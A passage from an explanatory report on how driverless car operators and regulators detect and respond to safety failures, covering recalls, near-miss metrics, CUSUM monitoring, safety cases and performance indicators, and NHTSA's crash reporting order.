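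This arrangement can work quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gives these dates. Waymo could act within hours because it only needed to know the conditions in which the car had failed. It was still developing the permanent software remedy when it filed the recall.

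A restriction is harder to design when the cause is unclear. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and five more did something similar on 19 April. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone.

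The April measures dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could learn about beforehand, so they did little to help a car that misjudged the cones in front of it. The committee restricted freeway driving a second time, until engineers had found and addressed the causes. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. The hazard remained, however, and in November California barred the cars from its freeways after more incursions. Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, one of them because cars were entering closed freeway lanes, as Rivers reports.

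Zoox also restricts operations while it works on a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) records that Zoox resumed driving in all its service areas in April 2025 only after confirming that an update was in place. At Cruise, by contrast, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet the day after the collision, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused. Cruise paused its driverless cars on 26 October, more than three weeks later and two days after California suspended its permit.

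### Near misses, violations and crashes

Crashes and injuries are lagging measures because they reveal a danger after it has done harm, while near misses and traffic violations are leading measures that may reveal it sooner. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes the usual model of how these events relate, the safety pyramid. It has a few fatal crashes at the top, larger numbers of injuries and minor crashes beneath them, and ordinary encounters and near misses below those.

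Besides time to collision, engineers use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car clears a crossing 0.8 seconds before a cyclist reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. Time to collision might not flag this encounter, because the car and the cyclist would never have been in the same place at once.

The pyramid is useful for prediction only if more near misses go with more crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested this for hard braking, using data from cars connected to Google's Android Auto. It compared braking rates with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. California's local roads had around 30,000 hard-braking events and 7.5 crashes per million miles, or roughly 4,000 events for each crash.

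In both Virginia and California, roads with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjustment for features such as road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the braking rate is associated with about 17 per cent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 per cent more in California. An operator that applied the Virginia figure in California would greatly overestimate the change in crashes associated with a change in braking.

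The study is good evidence that hard braking can help identify dangerous places. One merge between two Bay Area freeways had over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways and more than 80 crashes in ten years. However, the study compared roads, and the cars had human drivers, so it doesn't show that a driverless fleet will crash less after a release that makes it brake hard less often.

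*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures in general are reliable for ranking the severity of encounters but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. There is no agreement on how dangerous a time to collision between 1 and 2.5 seconds is, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely.

Hard braking by a driverless car can also be dangerous in itself. In Las Vegas in April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist trying to overtake hit it from behind. Zoox took interim measures the next day, according to NHTSA (2025), but three days after that another motorcycle hit the back of a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco. Counting hard stops helped NHTSA identify the defect. Using the same count as a target for engineers would be risky, because they could lower it by making the car slower to brake for pedestrians.

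Traffic violations can reveal hazards that near misses don't. If a car passes a school bus that has its stop arm out and no child is near the car's path, time to collision and post-encroachment time both look fine, but on some later pass a child will be there. The operator can measure this hazard directly by counting passes per encounter with a loading bus, provided that the software recognises the buses.

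### Telling a real rise from bad luck

Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault while analysing an increase in how often its cars passed buses, according to NHTSA. The company hasn't disclosed how large an increase prompted the analysis or what statistical test it used. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a test can work.

Suppose cars mishandle one kind of encounter once in 10,000 times, and an update raises this to 10 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of producing no failures (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the developer could easily release the update. If the fleet then meets 3,000 such encounters a day, engineers should expect three failures a day instead of 0.3.

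A single bad day is weak evidence that the failure rate has risen, because even at the old rate, two or more failures would occur on about one day in 27. A sequential test avoids this problem by adding up the evidence as it arrives. A well-known example is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection.

Engineers keep a running score that starts at zero. Each day they add the number of failures and subtract an allowance, here 1, which lies between the normal daily rate and the rate they want to detect. They reset the score to zero if it falls below zero, and investigate if it reaches a chosen threshold. At the old rate the score stays near zero most of the time. After the update it climbs by about two a day. For example, if the score is at zero, two failures on one day and three on the next would take it to 1 and then to 3.

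A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay:

| Threshold | Average time to detect the bad update | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 days | 201 days |
| 3 | 2.1 days | 4.3 years |
| 4 | 2.6 days | 34 years |

A threshold of 4 looks like a good trade-off for one behaviour, but an operator has many to watch. With 1,000 separate scores like this one, it would get about five false alarms a day at a threshold of 2, two every three days at a threshold of 3, and one every 12 days at a threshold of 4.

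Small deteriorations take much longer to find. If the update had only doubled the failure rate, to 0.6 a day, an alarm with a threshold of 3 would take 84 days on average to go off, and the operator would probably have replaced the software by then. A smaller allowance would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

The calculation also assumes a steady number of independent encounters. When schools close for the summer, the cars meet fewer school buses, so a low count of bus violations isn't evidence of better driving. Engineers therefore have to adjust the allowance to the number of encounters. If five cars follow one another into the same closed ramp, the score rises by five, even though the cause may be a single missing sign.

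Detection is often the quickest part of the process. With a threshold of 3, the invented fleet would have about six failures before the alarm. Waymo took 56 days from the first known school bus event to update its last car. At three failures a day, the invented fleet would have 168 failures in that time, nearly all after the alarm. An operator can avoid most of these by restricting its cars while engineers look for the cause, though false alarms will sometimes interrupt the service.

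### What the cars' own records miss

This monitoring works only if the failures are recorded. If a trigger caught only three in ten, the hypothetical fleet would record 0.9 failures a day after the update, and the same CUSUM would take an average of 20 days to raise an alarm instead of two. If the trigger caught none, the alarm would go off only by chance.

A trigger flags only the events that someone has thought to define. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox car that drove into a fire scene in June 2026. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and crews had not yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under a remote worker's guidance. The braking would probably have set off an ordinary trigger. If the car had passed smoothly through the smoke and missed the firefighters, its log might have looked like that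 of any other trip.

A car that misreads a scene may also mislabel its own record of it. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which found that the pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. Cruise's software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. When one wheel began spinning against her leg, the car registered a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to the lawyers' inquiry. Searching the software's labels for a pedestrian under a moving car would therefore have missed this incident.

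Human answers can also introduce errors into the record. On East Oltorf Street in January, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that the school bus ahead had no active signals. If the review software accepted that answer, it would classify the car as driving lawfully past a parked bus.

Waymo acknowledges that without a good Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". But the Critic is built on the same AI model as the driving software and the simulator. If that model mistakes a stop arm for part of the bus, the car may drive past it, the Critic may miss the error, and the simulator may fail to reproduce it. Unlike the car, the Critic doesn't have to react in a fraction of a second, and it can in principle use what the cameras recorded afterwards. How much independence this gives it would have to be measured, and Waymo's published accounts don't include such measurements.

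An operator could check how often its software misses events by having people review a random sample of driving that the software passed as normal. Suppose they watch 1,000 hours and find nothing wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, the software could still be missing up to three events per 1,000 hours, or 300 in a week of 100,000 hours. This kind of review can reveal a high rate of missed events, but ruling out a low rate would take a very large sample.

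### What people outside can see

School bus cameras work independently of Waymo's software. The Austin school district supplied video of the cars passing its buses, and its police had issued 20 citations when Fox Business published *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In the January case, the NTSB used video evidence, and the bus had several external cameras, including some that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms.

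An independent list of failures also helps to measure how many the operator misses. In a hypothetical example, bus cameras record 20 illegal passes, and the operator's triggers caught 12 of them. This suggests that the triggers catch about 60 per cent of illegal passes, so if they caught 30 in all, the true total is probably about 50. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

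Blatant passes are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. The method also works only for events that outsiders can recognise. A bus camera records a car that ignores a stop arm, but a bystander cannot tell that a car detected a pedestrian half a second late.

Passengers, police and fire crews report some of the situations that cameras miss. Waymo uses feedback from riders and local communities alongside its Critic. Even so, after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo had records of fewer cars moved by emergency crews than the city knew about.

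Outsiders usually need the operator's data to explain what they saw. Video could show that the car on East Oltorf Street drove past the bus, but not the question the car sent to Michigan or the answer, "No." School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a US Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote assistance.

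## Safety cases that are checked against field data

An operator may learn from field monitoring that its cars failed to yield to 19 pedestrians last month. Whether that is too many depends on how many such failures the operator expected when it judged the cars safe enough to release, and on why it considered that number acceptable. A safety case records both, so people can later compare them with events on the road.

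### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim. In its safety case, Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, claims that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". No test can settle a claim that broad, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as test results, analyses or audits. The argument is the reasoning for why the broad claim follows if the narrower ones are true.

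Philip Koopman (2021), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates a safety case with the claim that a system avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the system detects pedestrians and manoeuvres to avoid them. Three narrower claims, each with its own evidence, support this argument: the system detects pedestrians, it steers around those it has detected, and it stops if it can't steer around them.

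A safety argument can fail even if all its evidence is sound. A car might pass every test of detecting, steering and stopping and still hit someone who steps out from behind a bus, because the argument included no claim about how fast the car should approach a place it can't see into.

Real safety cases are much larger than Koopman's example. Chen and colleagues applied their template to parts of the development of a driving system at Wayve, a British company, and calculated that a complete case would have at least 150 branches. Some of the evidence doesn't come from driving. For example, the template requires the testers' CVs and a check of their qualifications to support the claim that suitable people run the tests.

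UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' safety standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It defines "safe" as having a level of risk, after mitigation, that the safety case defines as acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this makes the creator of the safety case responsible for deciding what "safe" means.

### Measurements tied to claims

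UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). People were using the term for almost any measurement, so Koopman, who led the standard's development, worked with Kane to tighten the definition in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under their definition, an SPI must have a measured metric, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that depends on comparing the two.

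Anything else is an ordinary key performance indicator. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers, but it may have little to do with crashes. Even a plainly safety-related number doesn't qualify unless its threshold comes from the safety argument for that particular car. If one camera misses 1 per cent of objects, that may be fine in a car whose other sensors catch them but dangerous in a car without those sensors.

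When a safety performance indicator (SPI) breaches its threshold, the claim attached to it is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim can also be false while its SPI stays within its threshold, because the metric catches only some of the ways the claim can fail.

UL 4600 requires an operator to have leading safety performance indicators (SPIs), not only lagging ones. The operator must record which system configuration produced each piece of SPI data, which matters for a fleet whose software changes every few weeks. When planning an update, it must consider whether the SPIs need updating too. The standard also strongly recommends comparing predictions from the leading indicators with later data from the lagging ones, and adjusting the leading indicators accordingly.

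### A breach at the crossing

A hypothetical taxi fleet's safety case might claim that its cars fail to yield in no more than 1 of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian at marked crossings without traffic lights. A failure means that someone on the crossing has to stop or step back for the car. Software flags possible failures in the recordings and reviewers confirm them.

The fleet has 800,000 such encounters every four weeks, so the claim allows for an average of eight failures. Chance will sometimes produce more, so the company sets the threshold at 16 failures in four weeks, which a fleet performing exactly as claimed would reach less than 1 per cent of the time. Koopman and Kane similarly argue that a single rare incident may be one that the safety case allowed for, so the operator has to look at the history of the whole fleet.

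The company also has a leading indicator for the narrower claim that the cars detect pedestrians in time. The cars must detect at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in plain view no later than three seconds before reaching the crossing.

Then, in one four-week period, reviewers confirm 19 failures, or 2.4 per 100,000 encounters. The detection indicator is still within its threshold. Of the 19 failures, 14 happened beside bus stops, where the pedestrian came out from behind a stopped bus. The cars detected these pedestrians almost as soon as they appeared but were going too fast to yield.

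A car travelling at 11 metres per second (25 mph), with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 14.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian could appear 8 metres ahead, the car must travel at no more than 8 metres per second (18 mph) to stop in time. The safety case contained no claim about limiting the car's speed where a pedestrian could appear within its stopping distance.

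The same day, the company lowers its cars' speed beside bus stops. It then changes the software and adds a claim that, when a car's view of a crossing is blocked, the car approaches slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. The company gives this claim its own tests and its own SPI, the share of these approaches that are too fast. A car can calculate whether its approach is too fast from its speed and its sensors' view, without detecting whether anyone is behind the bus, so the company can find a problem before a pedestrian has to jump back.

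Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to check whether the indicators themselves work. One would have flagged this breach, because it detects cases where the indicator on a high-level claim fails but none of the indicators beneath it does, which means that the lower ones give too little warning. Another detects breaches that continue after the operator has responded to them. Applied to school buses, it would have flagged Waymo's November 2025 hotfix by January 2026, whatever the reason for the later passes.

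### An argument that is never finished

The invented company had to change the structure of its argument, but sometimes a smaller correction is enough. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) expect that some breaches early in commercial service will show only that a safety performance indicator's threshold, or the assumptions behind the indicator, need recalibrating.

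One approach divides the life of a safety argument into three phases. In "baselining", engineers choose a general template that isn't specific to any vehicle. In "evolution", they fill in its blanks, delete what doesn't apply and add what is missing as the design develops. "Continuous maintenance" starts at deployment, when field data can lead them to recalibrate a safety performance indicator (SPI), restructure the argument or correct the template.

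Their example is a truck that drives between freight hubs and is not designed for heavy snow. The template includes claims that the truck measures the conditions correctly and recognises when it has left its ODD, but no claim that it then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Loba and colleagues add this claim and note that such omissions should also be corrected in the template, since other projects may start from it. They suggest monitoring how often the truck fails to detect snowfall and how often its minimal risk manoeuvres end in a stable stop. If the truck misses heavy snow too often, the developer may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors.

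The example explains the life cycle clearly, but it is a diagram of a small argument and isn't based on a real fleet. It can't show whether a company that worked this way would find gaps in its safety case sooner.

### What ISO and the operators expect after deployment

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles* (2025), is a technical specification for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its chapter on operation covers field monitoring, cybersecurity monitoring, system changes, inspection and repair, and crash and incident management. It defines incidents to include near misses and any anomaly that could cause harm in future.

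Chen and colleagues turn these headings into tasks. After an incident, the developer finds the cause, corrects it and updates the safety documents. Before changing the system, the developer assesses the effects, repeats the regression tests, revalidates the system and updates the safety case. For monitoring, they suggest tracking performance statistically over time and combining data from the whole fleet.

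The specification exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it came out in April 2025, which would cover the driverless taxis then on American roads. ISO marked it for revision that December.

Aurora has published more of its safety case than most operators. The safety case includes the claim that "Safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". This describes the company's process, and it could be true even if every indicator were outside its limit. Aurora also says it uses field data to look for trends, regressions and unexpected behaviour.

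Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives hard braking as an example of an SPI. The company investigates if the rate of hard braking rises or departs from past rates. This check is useful, but the report gives no threshold or claim, so the measure is not yet an SPI by Koopman and Kane's definition. Comparison with past rates would also fail to detect a rate that had been too high from the start.

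BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* acknowledges that the technology may bring risks that the company's estimates left out, and gives this as a reason for monitoring its Level 3 cars. BMW can then use field data to test the estimates as well as the cars.

### Updating confidence while the cars drive

A traditional safety case is a document revised from time to time. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", also called dynamic assurance cases, in which data from operation continually update the developer's confidence in the argument. Herd and Heinemann describe a 2024 version by Denney and Pai that uses ordinary probability. This version uses counts from operation to revise the developer's earlier estimates, then enters the revised estimates into a model of the system's safety layers to calculate a new estimate of risk.

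Suppose testing showed 2 missed pedestrians in 20,000 encounters, and the fleet then misses 9 in another 20,000. The combined total is 11 in 40,000, which raises the estimated miss rate from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000. If a backup braking system fails to prevent a collision in one of every hundred misses, the estimated collision rate rises from 1 to 2.75 per million encounters.

This estimate treats old and new data alike. If something changed when the cars entered service, the current miss rate is probably nearer 4.5 per 10,000, and including the good test results makes the problem look smaller than it is.

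Herd and Heinemann's own method reacts more sharply. It uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Their claim concerns the traffic cone detector whose test results appeared earlier. In each camera frame, a monitor divides the number of cones missed by the number present within a set distance. A frame in which the detector misses at least half of them is a violation. Every ten frames, the monitor forms an opinion *ω*ₛ from the violations and clean frames, and uses it to update the opinion *ω* about the claim:

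*ω*′ = ¬*ω*ₛ ⊠ (*ω* ⊕ *ω*ₛ)

The ⊕ operator combines the new evidence with the old, in effect by adding the counts. The ¬ operator swaps belief and disbelief, so that a violation counts against the claim. The ⊠ operator then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations.

The table shows the effect on a hypothetical opinion. It assumes that the share of belief moved equals the disbelief from the ten frames, which is one-sixth when two of them are violations.

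| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| After ten clean frames | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| After two violations, adding counts only | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| After two violations, full rule | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

With simple counting, two bad frames in ten would leave belief where it was. The extra penalty makes it fall.

Herd and Heinemann tried the method in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector misjudged several cones, probably because some stood in front of others, and belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. In a comparison of three drives, repeated violations lowered belief, a drive without violations raised it, and a short night drive left much of the uncertainty in place. The rule therefore behaves as designed, but they did not test whether a fall in belief gives useful warning of a dangerous failure,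 or whether other methods would do better.

How long the warning lasts depends heavily on the starting opinion. In the table's example, 20 clean frames bring belief back above 0.80. If the starting opinion instead comes from the detector's full test record, with no uncertainty added by hand, the same two violations cut belief from 0.96 to 0.80, and restoring it takes almost 9,000 clean frames. Engineers would need to justify the uncertainty they add as carefully as any threshold.

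The method also assumes that each group of ten frames is independent of the others, although a car passing a row of cones sees mostly the same cones in consecutive groups. Herd and Heinemann leave this problem to later work. They suggest that operators act only when a fall in confidence persists, which would prevent overreaction to a brief lapse but also delay the response to a real fault.

### Who chooses the threshold

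Underwriters Laboratories states that UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. An operator can therefore set a lenient threshold, or loosen one that has become inconvenient, and still follow the standard. If the invented taxi company raised its limit from 16 failures to 25, a fleet that failed to yield 2.4 times as often as claimed would pass about nine times in ten.

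Recalibration is sometimes right, as Loba and colleagues say, because a threshold that constantly triggers false alarms is useless. But the operator should have to explain what it has learned that shows the old threshold was wrong. The SPI format makes this possible because it ties the threshold to a claim. If the operator raises the limit to 25, it must either admit that the cars fail to yield more often than claimed and argue that this is still acceptable, or accept a weaker check on the original claim. A reviewer can see either change if the operator keeps the old versions.

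Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, also objects to the usual top-level claim, the absence of unreasonable risk. He reads it as meaning that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled, and compares relying on it to choosing food because it isn't poisonous. A company can set every threshold to match that claim and still have too low a standard for safety.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

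People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. If they gather evidence first and build the argument around it, they tend to make the claims they can already support. Loba and colleagues warn that this bias has contributed to severe accidents, and cite the official review of the fire that destroyed Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft.

Safety evidence can be accurate but selective. Aurora recreated fatal truck crashes from its Dallas–Houston route in simulation and reports that its system would have prevented all 29 in which it could have been driving the truck that started the crash. This is encouraging, but human drivers started all of those crashes, so the set can't include mistakes that only a computer would make.

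One remedy is to include in the safety case the reasons why its claims might be false. Assurance 2.0, which Chen and colleagues build on, calls these reasons "defeaters", and the developer must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This helps only if somebody thinks of the right objections, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias remains a practical problem.

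Koopman argues for SPIs because any safety case may overlook a reason why a claim is false, or rest on an assumption that is less true than its writers believed. An SPI can expose such a mistake even if nobody foresaw its cause. In the taxi example, nobody had thought about buses blocking the view, but the count of failures to yield still rose.

### Outside assessors

Few outsiders can check this, because companies keep most of their safety cases private. Aurora says that for years it was the only company to have published its safety case framework, and it released only the top four levels. Outsiders can see which claims Aurora makes but generally can't tell whether the field data support them.

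Independent assessment partly makes up for what a company won't publish, since an assessor can read it. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed how Waymo writes claims, chooses evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff to check whether they follow the policies. They found that the programme met an international standard, ISO 15026-2, and the guidance of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

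An audit like this could catch a company that has a safety case but does not use it. However, this audit examined the programme, and Waymo's announcement does not report that the auditors recalculated SPIs from raw field data or judged whether the thresholds are strict enough.

TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, with a site visit of several days, and found that it followed industry best practice. Waymo published both results in November 2025, two months before the remote assistant's mistake about the school bus in Austin. That mistake shows why an assessor should also ask for the error rate, but it doesn't discredit the audit, since good training can't prevent every mistake. Some authorities, unlike the public, can demand to see a safety case.

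### Harm that comes without warning

Ratiu and colleagues list eleven ways an argument based on SPIs could fail. For example, leading indicators may not give staff enough time to respond, and the response may come too late or not work. One of their meta-SPIs detects that a team is falling behind when the same indicator is breached again before anyone has finished analysing the last breach. They say this calls for immediate contingency measures. In extreme cases, the operator may have to ground the fleet.

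Rare harms like the Cruise collision are harder to catch, because a count of them stays at zero until somebody is hurt. Operators can sometimes detect a rising risk earlier by monitoring each layer of protection separately. Suppose a fleet has 200,000 pedestrian encounters a week. Its detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, its backup brake is unavailable in 1 encounter in 10,000, and a collision requires both failures. If the failures are independent, the operator should expect one collision in 10 million encounters, or about one a year. But it will record about 200 missed pedestrians and 20 brake faults every week, enough to notice within days if either number doubles. If a single cause, such as a power fault, can disable both layers at once, collisions will be more frequent, and neither count will necessarily change much beforehand.

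Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, accept that nobody can measure a new car's fatality rate before release. They would allow deployment only after the developer has tested as far as practicable, applied rigorous engineering standards, set up a strong system for learning from the field, and shown a transparent safety culture. Safety performance indicators (SPIs) are part of the system for learning from the field, and they can't make up for poor engineering before release.

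Ratiu and colleagues also propose a monitor for losses that occur when no lower-level SPI has been breached. The operator would learn from it that the safety case had a gap, but only after the loss.

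## Crash and incident reporting in the United States

Operators keep most of their safety cases and field data private, so the federal regulator, NHTSA, relies heavily on crash reports to learn how driverless cars perform in service. Since 2021, its Standing General Order (SGO) has required certain companies to submit these reports. IIHS (2026), an insurer-funded research institute, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles.

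The older federal rules were of little use for tracking crashes involving automated driving. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), manufacturers reported deaths and injuries only once a quarter, and only after someone had made a claim against them or alleged a defect. The reports also didn't identify which cars had automated driving.

### Who reports, and what counts as a crash

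The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with it. In May 2026 there were 106 such companies, including carmakers, software developers and taxi operators. They must report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system, which a human driver supervises.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company may have to report a crash even if its own car touches nothing. For example, when a driverless taxi brakes sharply and the driver behind swerves into a lamp post, the company has to report the crash if the braking contributed to it or somebody alleges that it did.

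A crash must be reported only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed control to a person two seconds before impact. The rule matters for Level 2 cars and for test cars with a specialist at the wheel, but makes little difference for a driverless taxi, which has nobody to hand control to.

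The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, meaning information from any source, verified or not. The company has five calendar days to report if anyone was killed or taken to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag went off. The five-day deadline also applies to ADS crashes in which any vehicle had to be towed away. Reports of less serious ADS crashes are due by the 15th of the following month. Late or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

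NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it will receive about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, 2,810 of them with the five-day deadline.

### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several requirements. These are the main changes for an ADS:

| | Before | Since 16 June 2025 |
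|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update if key facts change |
| Airbag or tow-away only | Five days | Five days |
| Other crashes | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the ADS car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| A month with no crashes | Report anyway | No report |
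| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. It also found that most companies contacted it immediately about serious crashes. But companies don't have to do this, and an early account can be incomplete, as Cruise's was in 2023.

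The damage threshold excludes from reporting many crashes in which another driver bumped a stationary car, which are rarely the ADS's fault. It also excludes minor crashes in which someone rear-ended a driverless car that had braked unnecessarily, as Zoox's cars sometimes did. NHTSA says that it still receives reports of the more severe crashes of this kind and that minor ones seldom help its investigations. Individual reports of minor crashes probably are little help, but a cluster of small rear-end collisions could reveal a braking fault before anyone is hurt.

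The threshold also makes trends harder to interpret. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could come entirely from the new criteria.

### The 2026 renewal

The order lasts three years from April 2025. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to collect the information. OMB last approved the collection in March 2023, for three years.

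On 4 March 2026, NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). By 26 May it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. Under the Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a company that failed to report during such a gap might have a defence. In early June, OMB had not yet decided on the request. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

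Most of the fourteen comments on the March notice supported renewal. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle administrators, was among the supporters. The carmakers' association, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected to continuing the order in its current form. It asked NHTSA to

- stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems
- exclude minor property damage
- shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a UN regulation
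- allow five business days instead of five calendar days.

The Alliance also argued that NHTSA had underestimated the work involved. Manufacturers have to check every crash they hear about, not only those they end up reporting, and they submitted about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under the older rules. This criticism is fair, but NHTSA estimates the total labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or some $22,000 per company. Even ten times that amount would be modest for a company developing a self-driving car.

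Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supported the renewal but wanted stronger reporting. It mainly objected that a manufacturer that doesn't collect crash data may never receive "notice" of a crash. Ford, for example, learned from a social media post about a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance, two weeks after it happened. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports proposed that any manufacturer technically able to monitor its cars be required to identify and report crashes.

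NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It said that the 30-second window allows for confusion over whether the person or the system is driving, and that changing it would make new reports harder to compare with older ones. It also pointed out that the definition of notice already covers information from any source. That doesn't answer Consumer Reports' objection, because in the Ford cases no information had reached the company. This reporting gap is much smaller for driverless taxis, which send data directly to their operators.

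### A collision near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 a.m., a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned into a side street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes what happened next from video recorded by the car and the school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her with its front right corner.

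She fell, then walked to the kerb. Her injuries were minor and she did not need to go to hospital. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it waited for the police.

Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the day it happened and filed its SGO report on 28 January, the last day allowed. NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January too. Nobody went to hospital, so the five-day deadline probably applied only because the car had struck a pedestrian.

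NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation, states that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. In the NTSB's later account, the SUV was waiting in the queue. Differences like this are common in early accounts, and a drawback of fast reporting is that companies have to file before they know all the facts.

NHTSA set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, whether it obeys speed limits there, and what it did after the impact. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before it. The car may have been within the limit but still going too fast for a street where children were getting out of cars.

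Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that by its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If this is right, the car's braking probably spared her a worse injury. But this compares only reactions to the same situation, and a careful human driver might have approached more slowly. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 7.3 metres to stop from 17 mph but only 2.9 metres from 10 mph.

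In an investigation, NHTSA can request much more information than the SGO form collects. Waymo's reply to the agency reproduces its questions in full. NHTSA asked how many times each car had driven through a school zone or picked up and dropped off passengers in one, how Waymo identifies the zones and their speed limits, and what related complaints and citations it had received in three years. It also requested video of incidents that the SGO did not require Waymo to report. NHTSA could use the number of school-zone trips to calculate a rate, which it can't do from crash reports.

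The report got NHTSA's attention within days, but no outcome of the investigation appears to have been published, including on whether the car was driving too fast. On 9 November, more than nine months after the investigation opened, Claims Journal still mentioned it without a result. The NTSB was also still investigating in September and had not determined a probable cause.

### What the published reports can't show

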